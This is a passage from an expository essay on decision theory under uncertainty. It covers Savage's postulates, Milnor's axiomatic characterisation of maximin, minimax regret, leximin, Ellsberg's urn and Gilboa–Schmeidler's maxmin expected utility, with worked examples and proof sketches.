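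6. *Small events* (P6). If A ≻ B, then for any outcome x we can divide the states into finitely many events such that putting x in place of either act's outcomes on any one of those events leaves A ≻ B.
7. *Comparison with single outcomes* (P7). If act A is no better than any outcome that act B can yield, A is no better than B. If A is no worse than any of them, A is no worse than B. The same goes for acts that differ only on some event, when we compare outcomes on that event.

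Whether P3 holds depends on how we describe outcomes. Savage imagines someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. They prefer the bathing suit but would prefer the racket if they learned the picnic wouldn't be near water. This would violate P3 if owning the suit were an outcome. Savage therefore treats buying the suit as an act, whose outcomes include a swim with friends.

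For P4, Savage imagines someone holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer them a dollar if the egg they choose is good, and they choose the brown one. If they would have chosen the white one had the prize been a penny, we couldn't say which egg they thought more likely to be good.

Anyone who believes that some coin is fair can easily accept P6. Twenty tosses divide the states into about a million events, and changing an act on only one of these events would rarely matter. Since we can't divide a single state, the postulate requires infinitely many states.

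### From bets to probabilities

Savage counts one event as at least as probable as another if the agent is at least as willing to bet on it as on the other. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, writes out the proof that P1 to P5 make this ordering behave like probability. The ordering is complete and transitive, no event ranks below the impossible event, and the certain event ranks above the impossible one. Adding the same event to two others that don't overlap with it leaves their order unchanged. This last property follows from the sure-thing principle, because the addition only changes an outcome that both bets share, from the losing prize to the winning one.

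P6 lets us turn the ordering of events into numerical probabilities. We can divide the states into, say, 1,000 events of nearly equal probability and count how many it takes to match a given event. If it takes about 373, the event's probability is about 0.373, and finer divisions determine it exactly. Only one probability function agrees with the ordering. An act with finitely many outcomes then works like a lottery, so Savage could construct utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

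### Testing the worst-state agent

Four acts that depend on one coin toss are enough to test most of the postulates.

| Act | Heads | Tails | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B′ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Ordering* holds because the agent ranks acts by a real number.

A maximin agent violates the *sure-thing principle*. A and B share the outcome 0 on tails, and replacing it with 2 gives A′ and B′. The agent is indifferent between A and B but prefers A′ to B′. As with mixtures of lotteries, changing the shared outcome can create or remove a tie, but it can't reverse a strict preference.

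*State-by-state monotonicity* fails for the same acts. The agent is indifferent between A and B, even though A is better on heads and the acts don't differ otherwise. Heads isn't null, because it affects the choice between A′ and B′.

*Prize independence* holds. Unless an event is certain, a bet on it pays the losing prize in at least one state, so the agent values the bet at the losing prize. It values a bet on a certain event at the winning prize. It therefore ranks the bets the same way for every pair of prizes. But no probability function matches this ranking. The agent is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on an impossible event, so heads would need probability zero. Yet it prefers a bet on "heads or tails" to a bet on tails alone, so heads would also need a positive probability.

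*Non-triviality* holds as long as the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

*Small events* fails even with more states than the two sides of a coin. Let the state be the exact point where a dart lands on a board. The agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1. If we replace the 2 with 0 on any part of the board, however small, the worst outcome drops to 0 and the preference reverses. Improving an act on a small part of the board can also reverse a preference. An act that yields 0 at one point and 2 everywhere else is worse than a sure 1. However we divide the board, some part contains that point, and putting 2 there makes the act better than a sure 1. The half of continuity that corresponds to this second case held for lotteries, because mixing a bad lottery with a better one never removes the bad lottery's worst outcome.

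*Comparison with single outcomes* holds. If A's score is no higher than any of B's outcomes, it is no higher than their greatest lower bound, which is B's score. If A's score is at least as high as every outcome of B, it is at least as high as B's score. Shared outcomes outside an event put the same upper limit on both scores, so they don't affect the argument.

### The businessman and the chocolate

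Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it without knowing who will win.

The worst-state agent reasons the same way. If buying has the better worst outcome among the states where the Republican wins, and also among those where the Democrat wins, it has the better worst outcome overall. The example therefore gives no reason to reject maximin. The agent violates Savage's principle only when it is indifferent in one of the two cases. It would prefer A to B if it knew the coin had landed heads, and would be indifferent if it knew the coin had landed tails. Savage's principle then requires it to prefer A before the toss, but it is indifferent.

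Maximin follows the businessman's reasoning even when the two cases overlap. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, looked for simple decision rules that artificial agents could use. They call a policy with this property *closed under unions*. If the agent would take the same action when it knows that the state is in U and when it knows that the state is in V, it would also take that action when it knows only that the state is in U or V, whether or not U and V overlap.

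Their example is Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate and finds an unmarked bar. We can fill in some payoffs.

| | The bar is Swiss | The bar is from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | 3 | 1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 2 |

A worst-state agent eats the bar if it is either Swiss or French, because the worst payoff is 1 from eating it and 0 from leaving it. The agent also eats it if it is either Swiss or German, or if it could come from any of six countries including Switzerland. An agent who weights the countries equally would eat the bar in either two-country case, where eating averages 2 and leaving it averages 1. With six countries, this agent would leave it, because Switzerland's weight falls from a half to a sixth, so eating averages about 1.33 and leaving it about 1.67.

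Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with two actions and finitely many states, a policy is maximin under some assignment of values exactly when it is closed under unions. Such a policy takes much less storage than a list of what to do in every state of information. But closure under unions is a poor guide when the same good possibility keeps appearing alongside different bad ones.

### Milnor's axioms for complete ignorance

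Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied several rules for choosing without probabilities. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates his axioms for finitely many states, with payoffs in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Six of them concern us first:

- *Ordering*: the agent ranks acts completely and transitively, and making another act available doesn't change how the existing ones rank.
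- *Symmetry*: the labels on states and acts don't matter.
- *Strong domination*: if A pays more than B in every state, A is better.
- *Continuity in payoffs*: if A is at least as good as B all along a sequence of problems, it is still at least as good when the payoffs reach their limits.
- *Convexity*: if A ~ B, an act that pays the average of A and B in each state is at least as good as either.
- *Deletion of repeated states*: if every act pays the same in two states, merging them changes nothing.

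The worst-state agent satisfies all six. It ranks acts by their minimum payoff, which doesn't depend on the other acts available, on how acts and states are labelled, or on whether a state is listed twice. Raising every payoff raises the minimum, and small changes in payoffs change the minimum only slightly. If two acts both have a minimum of m, their average is at least m in every state. Pessimists who rank lotteries violate continuity in probabilities, because a small change in probability can make a bad outcome possible, but continuity here concerns only changes in payoffs.

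Milnor proved that maximin is the only rule that satisfies these six axioms. The proof first shows that only an act's best and worst payoffs can matter, and then that the best payoff doesn't matter either.

We first show that if A's payoff is at least as high as B's in every state, then A is at least as good as B. Adding any small positive amount to each of A's payoffs makes A strictly better than B, by strong domination. As that amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the original A is at least as good as B.

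An act can be written as a list of payoffs, one for each state. By symmetry, (0, 8) ties with (8, 0). Splitting the second state into two identical ones gives (0, 8, 8) and (8, 0, 0), which must also tie. By symmetry, (8, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 8). So (0, 0, 8) ties with (0, 8, 8), and any act (0, k, 8) with k between 0 and 8 must tie with both. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives this argument as a short version of a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The same argument works for any number of states.

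The second part uses a matrix with three rows.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D₂ | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| D₃ | 0 | 8 | 0 |

D₂ and D₃ tie by symmetry. D₁ is their average, so by convexity it is at least as good as D₂. But only the worst and best payoffs matter, so D₁ ranks the same as (0, 0, 4), which can't be better than D₂ because it has the same worst payoff and a lower best payoff. So D₁ and D₂ tie, and lowering the best payoff from 8 to 4 makes no difference. We can repeat the argument to lower it to 2, 1, ½ and so on. By continuity, D₂ ties with an act that pays 0 in every state.

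The same argument works for any worst payoff m and best payoff M, with (m + M)/2 in place of the entries of 4. The agent is therefore indifferent between any act and getting that act's worst payoff for certain. By strong domination, the agent prefers a higher certain payoff to a lower one, so it ranks acts by their worst payoffs, as maximin requires.

### Where the pessimism comes from

Convexity makes the agent pessimistic. The *Hurwicz rule* gives an act's best payoff a weight α between 0 and 1 and its worst payoff the remaining weight. It satisfies the other five axioms but violates convexity unless α is 0, because D₂ and D₃ both score 8α while D₁ scores 4α. Milnor also proved that if we replace convexity with the requirement that rescaling all payoffs doesn't change the ranking of acts, the Hurwicz rules are the only rules that satisfy the axioms.

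Convexity makes sense as a preference for hedging. D₁ pays 4 in each of two states, while D₂ and D₃ each bet everything on one of them. But D₁ has the same worst payoff as D₂ and D₃, so the hedge doesn't improve the agent's worst case. Convexity requires only that D₁ be no worse than D₂ or D₃, and the rest of the argument applies symmetry and merging of states repeatedly.

Maskin found it odd to use utilities from a theory of probability in a theory that excludes probabilities, so he gave a second characterisation in which only the order of the payoffs matters. It replaces convexity with two axioms. *Ordinality* requires that relabelling payoffs without changing their order never affects the ranking of acts. *Weak pessimism* requires that, in at least one case, the agent chooses an act over another whose best payoff is higher.

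Suppose the agent chooses (2, 3) over (1, 4). By ordinality, it must also choose (2, 3) over (1, 1,000,000), because the payoffs are in the same order. One cautious choice thus leads to extreme caution everywhere. Someone who thinks the size of a gain matters can reject ordinality for this reason.

With infinitely many states, maximin can also violate strong domination. Mosquera and colleagues let acts and states be integers, and give act a the payoff arctan(a − s) in state s. Act 2 has a higher payoff than act 1 in every state, but both payoffs approach −π/2 as s grows, so the agent is indifferent. To characterise maximin in such cases, they replace strong domination with the condition that if an act is worth choosing, so is any act whose payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in some. They accept dominated choices as part of caution, since a cautious agent mainly wants to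 avoid disasters. That defence is hard to accept here, because wanting to avoid disasters can't explain indifference to an improvement in every state.

### Adding a bonus to one state

Milnor also considered *column linearity*, under which adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes the amount as a bonus from nature, which the agent gets in that state whatever it chooses.

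The worst-state agent violates column linearity. Between (0, 10) and (1, 1), it chooses (1, 1). If we add 5 to both acts' payoffs in the first state, the acts become (5, 10) and (6, 1), and it chooses (5, 10). The difference between the acts in each state is the same as before, but the first act's worst payoff has risen from 0 to 5, while the second act's is still 1, in the second state.

An example that Savage takes from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann shows how much this can matter. Someone watches n tosses of a coin with an unknown probability p of heads. They then name a number q between 0 and 1, and pay a fine of (1 − q)² if the next toss lands heads or q² if it lands tails. Treat each possible value of p as a state. For a given q, the expected fine is

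p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Naming ½ gives an expected fine of ¼ in every state. Any policy that sometimes names another number has a higher expected fine when the coin is fair. The worst-state agent therefore always names ½, even after a million heads in a row, which Savage considers absurd.

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the number the person names, so column linearity lets us drop it. If we do, a worst-state agent uses the tosses to minimize the largest expected value of (q − p)². The lowest it can achieve is 1/(4(1 + √n)²), or about 0.002 after 100 tosses. Dropping a term that no choice can affect turns an absurd policy into a reasonable one, which is strong evidence that maximin responds to the wrong features of the problem.

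The agent also violates *admissibility*, which requires a strict preference for an act that is better in some state and worse in none. A and B in the coin table are one example. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) describes another, in which a firm must choose a whole-number price from 0 to 4 without knowing its rival's price. The product costs 1 to make, and the only customer will pay up to 4. The firm with the lower price makes the sale, and if the prices are equal, each firm earns half the profit on average. A price of 1 always earns nothing. A price of 3 earns 2 if the rival charges 4, 1 if the rival also charges 3, and nothing otherwise. The worst-state agent is indifferent between the two prices because each earns nothing in its worst state.

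### How other rules compare

*Equal weighting* ranks acts by the unweighted average of their payoffs across states. Milnor proved that it is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination and column linearity. Suppose there are two states. If two acts have the same total, we can write them as (a, d + x) and (a + x, d). By column linearity we can subtract a from the first state and d from the second, leaving (0, x) and (x, 0), which tie by symmetry. If one act has a higher total, we can subtract the same amount from both its payoffs to make the totals match. The reduced act ties with the other, and by strong domination the original is better than the reduced one. With more states, we can move payoffs between two states at a time in the same way.

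Under *minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, an act's shortfall in a state is the best payoff available there minus the act's own payoff. The rule chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. A bonus raises every payoff in a state by the same amount, including the best one, so the shortfalls don't change and column linearity holds. But the shortfalls depend on which acts are available. When only (0, 10) and (1, 1) are available, their largest shortfalls are 1 and 9, so the rule ranks (0, 10) higher. If (20, 0) is added, those shortfalls rise to 20 and 19, and the rule ranks (1, 1) above (0, 10). In the pricing example, minimax regret selects 3, where the largest shortfall is ½.

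The table takes α to be strictly between 0 and 1, and includes leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by looking at the next-worst payoffs.

| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal weighting | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added acts never change a ranking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
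| Admissibility | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity in payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convexity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deletion of repeated states | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The Hurwicz rule violates admissibility because it ignores every payoff between the best and the worst, so (0, 0, 8) ties with (0, 8, 8). With α at ¼, it prefers (3, 3) to (0, 10), but adding 5 to both acts' payoffs in the first state reverses the preference, so it prefers (5, 10) to (8, 3). Minimax regret violates admissibility when a third act determines the largest shortfall of the two acts being compared. If (0, 5) is available, (2, 0) and (1, 0) tie because each has a largest shortfall of 5. Leximin violates continuity because it prefers (ε, 1) to (0, 5) for every positive ε, but prefers (0, 5) to (0, 1).

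### Leximin keeps the sure-thing principle

Maskin's axioms for leximin include ordering, symmetry, admissibility, ordinality and weak pessimism. He also assumes *independence of non-discriminating states*, a form of the sure-thing principle under which adding states where the acts don't differ never changes their ranking. His last axiom is a weaker version of deletion of repeated states, which applies only when the acts being compared have no payoffs in common. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms.

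We can see why with two states. Compare (4, 1) with (3, 2), whose payoffs lie between 4 and 1. By ordinality, the agent must treat all pairs of this kind alike. If it were indifferent, (6, 1) and (5, 1) would both tie with (3, 2) and so with each other, which violates admissibility. So it either always prefers the act with the narrower range, as leximin does, or always prefers the one with the wider range, which weak pessimism rules out. With more states, we can match up equal payoffs and remove them, and the weaker deletion axiom then reduces what is left to two states. If there are infinitely many payoff levels, Maskin can do without the deletion axiom by treating each state as a person and using a theorem about ranking distributions of welfare.

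With finitely many states, leximin satisfies all of P1 to P5. A leximin agent prefers to bet on the event that contains more states, so its bets imply that all states are equally probable. If there are also only finitely many payoff levels, an expected-utility agent with equal probabilities and a steep enough utility function has exactly the same preferences.

Leximin depends on how we divide states, because it counts them. It prefers (1, 3) to (2, 1), because both have a worst payoff of 1 and the other payoffs are 3 and 2. If we duplicate the first state, the acts become (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 1). Their second-worst payoffs are 1 and 2, so the preference reverses. A worst-state agent is indifferent in both cases, because every act has a worst payoff of 1.

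### When some states are better than others

Milnor's theorem assumes that any payoff can occur in any state. Puppe and Schlag point out that this is often false. For example, a firm's best possible result in a recession may be worse than its worst possible result in a boom.

Suppose payoffs can be only 0 or 1 in a recession, and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. The firm must choose between two plans.

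| | Recession | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 20 |
| Plan B | 1 | 10 |

Maximin chooses B. A rule that ignores recessions whenever a boom is possible, and applies maximin to the booms alone, chooses A. Puppe and Schlag found that this rule satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Symmetry would normally exclude it, but we can't swap a recession payoff with a boom payoff when neither can occur in the other state. The axioms therefore allow the firm to ignore its worst state.

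If the payoffs possible in each state share a range, we can restore the theorem by adding certainty independence, the axiom that mixing every act with the same sure payoff doesn't change their ranking. Such mixing can bring all the payoffs into the shared range, where Milnor's proof works. A single shared payoff isn't enough. For example, if the only payoffs are 0 and 1 in one state and 1 and 20 in the other, the axioms allow either ranking of (0, 20) and (1, 1).

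This limits how far the theorem can justify worst-case planning. Someone who calls a state "the worst case" often means that things go badly there whatever they do. Milnor's axioms alone give no reason to concentrate on such a state.

### Dividing states or adding bonuses

Given ordering, symmetry and strong domination, we have to choose between deletion of repeated states and column linearity. Column linearity leads to weighting the states equally, which makes the ranking of acts depend on how we divide the states. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) compares the acts (8, 2) and (1, 7), whose averages are 5 and 4. If we split the second state in two, the averages become 4 and 5, so the preference reverses.

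We can split a state without changing anything in the world. For example, we can describe tails as one state, or as two, "tails and it rains in Lima" and "tails and it doesn't". The economist Ken Binmore asks why an agent who knows nothing should treat two copies of a state as separate and equally likely. Maskin thinks that deletion of repeated states captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom.

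A worst-state agent might therefore reject column linearity, and could add that a bonus changes which state is dangerous. Puppe and Schlag also find column linearity unintuitive. But they replace it with a form of independence, under which combining every act with the same unavoidable risk doesn't change the ranking. Maximin violates that too. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen act or (10, 0), the expected payoffs of the two acts change from (0, 10) and (1, 1) to (5, 5) and (5.5, 0.5), and the agent's preference reverses. The forecasting example is even harder to dismiss, since nobody should ignore a million tosses because of a cost they can't affect.

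Gustafsson proved that no rule can satisfy deletion of repeated states together with symmetry, admissibility, transitivity and indifference to added acts. The reason is in the first part of Milnor's proof, where (0, 0, 8) ties with (0, 8, 8) even though the second act is better in one state and worse in none. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for choosing under ignorance depends on how we divide the states, so we can't reject equal weighting for that reason alone.

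The conflict arises because we apply symmetry to every division at once. Someone who treats heads and tails alike has no reason to treat "heads", "tails and rain" and "tails and no rain" alike. If we drop symmetry, then ordering, strong domination, continuity and column linearity together require only that the agent rank acts by some weighted sum of their payoffs, and the weights need not be equal. When we split a state, we can split its weight too, so the ranking stays the same. If every weight is positive, the agent also satisfies admissibility. It then satisfies every axiom that equal weighting or maximin violates, but its weights are probabilities.

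An agent therefore has to choose between the two axioms only if it is so ignorant that it must treat the states symmetrically however we divide them. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever that ignorant. He imagines that you find a plastic bag in a park, and a friend offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. A maximin agent would refuse. You have no statistics about plastic bags, but you know enough not to treat the tetrahedron's presence and absence symmetrically.

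Gustafsson suggests keeping equal weights but dividing the states so that two are separate whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. Schwarz objects that after seeing 1,000 black ravens, someone who followed this rule might bet that the next one won't be black, because there are more ways for a raven not to be black. An agent who uses equal weights can thus ignore evidence as badly as a maximin agent does in the forecasting example. Column linearity alone doesn't have this problem, because the weights can depend on what the agent has seen.

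## Maximin over a set of probabilities

We often know more about the states than Milnor's axioms allow for, but not enough to settle on the exact probabilities that Savage's postulates lead to. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices of this kind in which many reasonable people violate Savage's postulates and don't want to obey them.

### The three-colour urn

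An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if the ball is one of that bet's winning colours.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer Red to Black, and Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for Red and 2/3 for Black-or-yellow.

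No probabilities fit these choices. An expected-utility maximiser who wants the money takes whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring Red to Black therefore requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

which gives P(black) > P(red), a contradiction. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, and the pairs differ only in what that payment is.

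The worst-state rule doesn't explain the choices either. Each bet could pay nothing, so a worst-state agent is indifferent among all four. Ellsberg thought that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, "without actually expecting the worst".

A worst-prior agent, who scores each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability measures, does make these choices. The table compares two such sets, with utility equal to dollars. One allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and the other allows only 20 to 40.

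| Bet | Score with 0 to 60 black balls | Score with 20 to 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 22.2 |
| Red-or-yellow | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Black-or-yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Any set gives the same two preferences if it contains one measure on which the chance of black is below 1/3 and another on which it is above 1/3.

Ellsberg proposed scoring a bet by a weighted average of its expected utility under the agent's best estimate and its lowest expected utility over all the distributions the agent considers reasonable. If the best estimate is 30 black balls, with a weight of two thirds, and the agent considers any number from 0 to 60 reasonable, this rule gives the same scores as the last column. So being fairly confident in one estimate can be equivalent to using maximin over a smaller set of distributions.

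### Acts that yield lotteries

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified Savage's framework by letting an act yield a lottery in each state instead of a fixed outcome. Such an act is like a ticket on a horse race whose winner determines which roulette wheel the holder gets to spin. The holder knows the odds on each wheel but is not told each horse's chance of winning.

We mix two acts state by state. An even mixture of Black and Yellow (a bet that pays $100 on yellow) gives a 50% chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow, and nothing if it is red. The chance of winning is therefore 1/3, however many of the 60 balls are black.

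If preferences over these acts satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and two mild conditions, they have an expected-utility representation with a unique probability measure over the states. The first condition, monotonicity, is that one act is at least as good as another if it yields at least as good a lottery in every state. The second is that the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

The worst-prior agent violates independence for these acts. If it considers every composition of the urn possible, it scores Black and Yellow at 0 each and is indifferent between them. Independence requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed evenly with Yellow. But Yellow mixed with itself still scores 0, while the mixture of Black and Yellow scores 33.3. The mixture scores higher because the two bets hedge each other, since compositions that are bad for one are good for the other.

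### Two changes to the axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler found axioms that allow for hedging. A *constant act* yields the same lottery in every state. For any acts f, g and h:

- *Ordering*: preferences are complete and transitive.
- *Certainty independence*: if h is a constant act, then f ≻ g exactly when pf + (1 − p)h ≻ pg + (1 − p)h, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: Jensen's continuity axiom, applied to acts.
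- *Monotonicity*: if f yields at least as good a lottery as g in every state, then f ≽ g.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if f ~ g, every mixture of f and g is at least as good as f.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion replace the full independence axiom. Certainty independence covers only mixtures with a constant act, which can't hedge anything because it adds the same amount in every state. For example, mixing Red and Black evenly with a sure $50 changes their scores from 33.3 and 22.2 to 41.7 and 36.1, so Red still ranks above Black. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preference. Uncertainty aversion, which resembles Milnor's convexity axiom, allows hedging to help the agent but never to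 make it worse off.

Preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, which ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and a set C of probability measures such that the agent ranks acts by their worst-prior score,

J(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Here u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f yields in state s. We can choose the zero and the unit of u.

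The set C is closed and convex, meaning it contains its limits and every weighted average of its members. If the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy, only one such set represents its preferences. Without convexity, several sets would represent the same preferences. For example, a set containing only the urns with 20 and 40 black balls gives every act the same score as the whole range between them, because an act's expected utility under an average of two measures is never lower than the smaller of its expected utilities under the two.

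### Why the axioms lead to a minimum

The proof starts with constant acts, which are in effect ordinary lotteries. For constant acts, certainty independence is the usual independence axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the utility function u.

We next score the other acts. By monotonicity, an act is no better than the best lottery it could yield and no worse than the worst. By continuity, some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as the act, and we use that mixture's expected utility as the act's score. Two acts whose expected utilities match in every state get the same score, again by monotonicity, so we can write the score as I(a), where a is the list of the act's expected utilities, one for each state.

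Certainty independence implies that I(ka) = k·I(a) for any positive k, and that adding c to every entry of a raises the score by c. Uncertainty aversion then gives

I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

To see why, suppose first that a and b have equal scores. Their even mixture scores at least as much as either, and doubling everything gives the inequality. If b has the lower score, we can raise every entry of b by the difference, apply the same argument, and subtract the difference from both sides.

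Take any list b. The lists that score at least as much as b form a convex set, and b lies on its edge. We can therefore draw a flat surface through b (a straight line, if there are two states) that has the whole set on one side. The slope of this surface gives each state a weight. Monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative, so we can rescale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as a probability measure. Under this measure, the average of b equals I(b), and the average of any other list a is at least I(a). If we collect the measures for every b, each list's score is its lowest average over the collection.

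Suppose an agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. It scores a bet that pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails at 4, using the measure that gives heads 0.4. It also scores the opposite bet at 4, using the measure that gives heads 0.6. An even mixture of the two bets is worth 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent scores it at 5.

### The same rule without lotteries

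Savage derived probabilities without assuming any, whereas the Anscombe–Aumann setting includes a roulette wheel with given odds. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, derived the worst-prior rule for acts that yield an amount from some range rather than a lottery.

They instead used *standard sequences* to define when one payoff is halfway between two others in utility. A sequence is built from an event, a better prize and a worse one, and a starting amount paid if the event doesn't happen. The next amount is higher by just enough to make up for getting the worse prize instead of the better one if the event happens. Repeating this produces a series of amounts equally spaced in utility, like the marks on a ruler. If the agent gives the event a weight of 0.4 and the two prizes differ by 3 units of utility, each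 step is 0.4 × 3 / 0.6 = 2 units.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues used these rulers to restate certainty independence and uncertainty aversion without mentioning lotteries. The range of amounts provides all the precision they need, so there can be as few as two states, whereas Savage's postulates require infinitely many.

### From one prior to all of them

The worst-prior agent maximises expected utility if C contains a single measure. If C contains every measure, the measure least favourable to an act puts all its weight on that act's worst state, so the agent follows the worst-state rule.

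Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, give the axiom for this extreme case. Replacing an act's payoffs in any two states with any weighted average of the two, the same in both states, must give an act at least as good as the original. The average can put all its weight on one state, so (0, 0) must be at least as good as (0, 10). By monotonicity it can't be better, so the two acts tie. By the same reasoning, every act ties with getting its worst payoff for certain. The agent with the uncertain coin violates this axiom, since it scores (0, 10) at 4 and (0, 0) at 0.

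This agent satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom when it knows the probabilities, whatever set it uses. If utility equals dollars, it trades a sure $1 for a gamble between $2 and $0 whenever the known chance of $0 is below one half. It can't make the Allais choices, because those involve only stated probabilities. Its preferences over acts also satisfy continuity. If an act's expected utility changes by at most 0.01 in every state, the act's score changes by at most 0.01.

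Of those axioms, the worst-prior agent therefore violates only independence, and only when we mix acts with something that varies across states. The worst-outcome agent also violates continuity, because it takes the minimum over outcomes with known probabilities. Someone who thinks rationality requires continuity can object to the worst-outcome agent on that ground, but not to the worst-prior agent.

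### Maximin in zero-sum games

The maximin player in von Neumann's minimax theorem also relies on expected utility. Suppose a player chooses the top or bottom row of this table while an opponent chooses the column. The numbers are the player's utilities, which the opponent wants to minimize.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 3 |

Choosing Bottom guarantees 1, but choosing Top with probability 1/3 gives an expected utility of 2 whichever column the opponent picks. No other strategy guarantees more, so 2 is the game's *value*. The value depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. If we change the 4 to 10, the order stays the same, but the value rises to 2.5 and the player should choose Top with probability 1/6. The recommended probabilities therefore make sense only if the utilities come from preferences over lotteries.

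Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a player would judge a game by its value, but their axioms don't imply this, as the philosopher Edward McClennen noted in 1976. An expected-utility maximiser who thought the opponent was likely to choose Left would choose Top and expect more than 2. Hart and colleagues set out to fill this gap. They treat a game as an act whose states are pairs of choices, so that the player controls the row and someone else controls the column. They keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, which they replace with two conditions:

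- Replacing two columns with the same weighted average of them never makes the game worse for the player.
- Replacing two rows with the same weighted average of them never makes the game better for the player.

Averaging columns takes away some of the opponent's control. In the example, averaging them equally turns every entry into 2, so the original game is no better than a sure 2. Averaging rows takes away some of the player's control, and weights of 1/3 and 2/3 also turn every entry into 2, so the original game is no worse than a sure 2. The player must therefore value it at exactly 2. The general proof works the same way, using the minimax theorem to find the weights.

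To compare games of different sizes, Hart and colleagues also assume that removing one of the opponent's options never hurts the player, that removing one of the player's own options never helps, and that adding an average of existing options changes nothing. They assume completeness only among games with the same options, and completeness across all games then follows from the other axioms.

Their theorem concerns how a player ranks games. As they point out, it doesn't automatically justify playing a maximin strategy in them.

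### What minimax regret keeps and what it gives up

Minimax regret is also a cautious rule, but it treats independence differently from maximin. Stoye (2011) considered an agent who has several possible probability models of the world but no probabilities for the models themselves. He found that von Neumann–Morgenstern independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. He also found that certainty independence is not crucial for characterising maximin, which fits with its absence from Milnor's axioms.

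In the earlier example, the maximin agent's preference reversed when a fair coin decided whether it got its chosen act or (10, 0). Minimax regret can't produce this reversal, because mixing every act with the same third act shrinks all the shortfalls in the same proportion, which preserves their order.

For the same reason, minimax regret doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices when the agent chooses between two bets at a time. We can treat each possible urn as a model. Black's chance of winning is 1/3 lower than Red's if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 higher if it has 60, so the two bets have the same maximum regret and the agent is indifferent. Making yellow a winning colour for both bets raises both chances equally in each urn, so the agent is also indifferent between Red-or-yellow and Black-or-yellow.

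But suppose we offer Yellow alongside Red and Black. If the urn has no black balls, Yellow wins with probability 2/3, so Black now falls short by 2/3. Red never falls short by more than 1/3, so the agent prefers it to Black. Similarly, if we add a bet on red or black to the other pair, the agent prefers Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow. Adding bets that the agent doesn't choose has given it Ellsberg's preferences in both cases.

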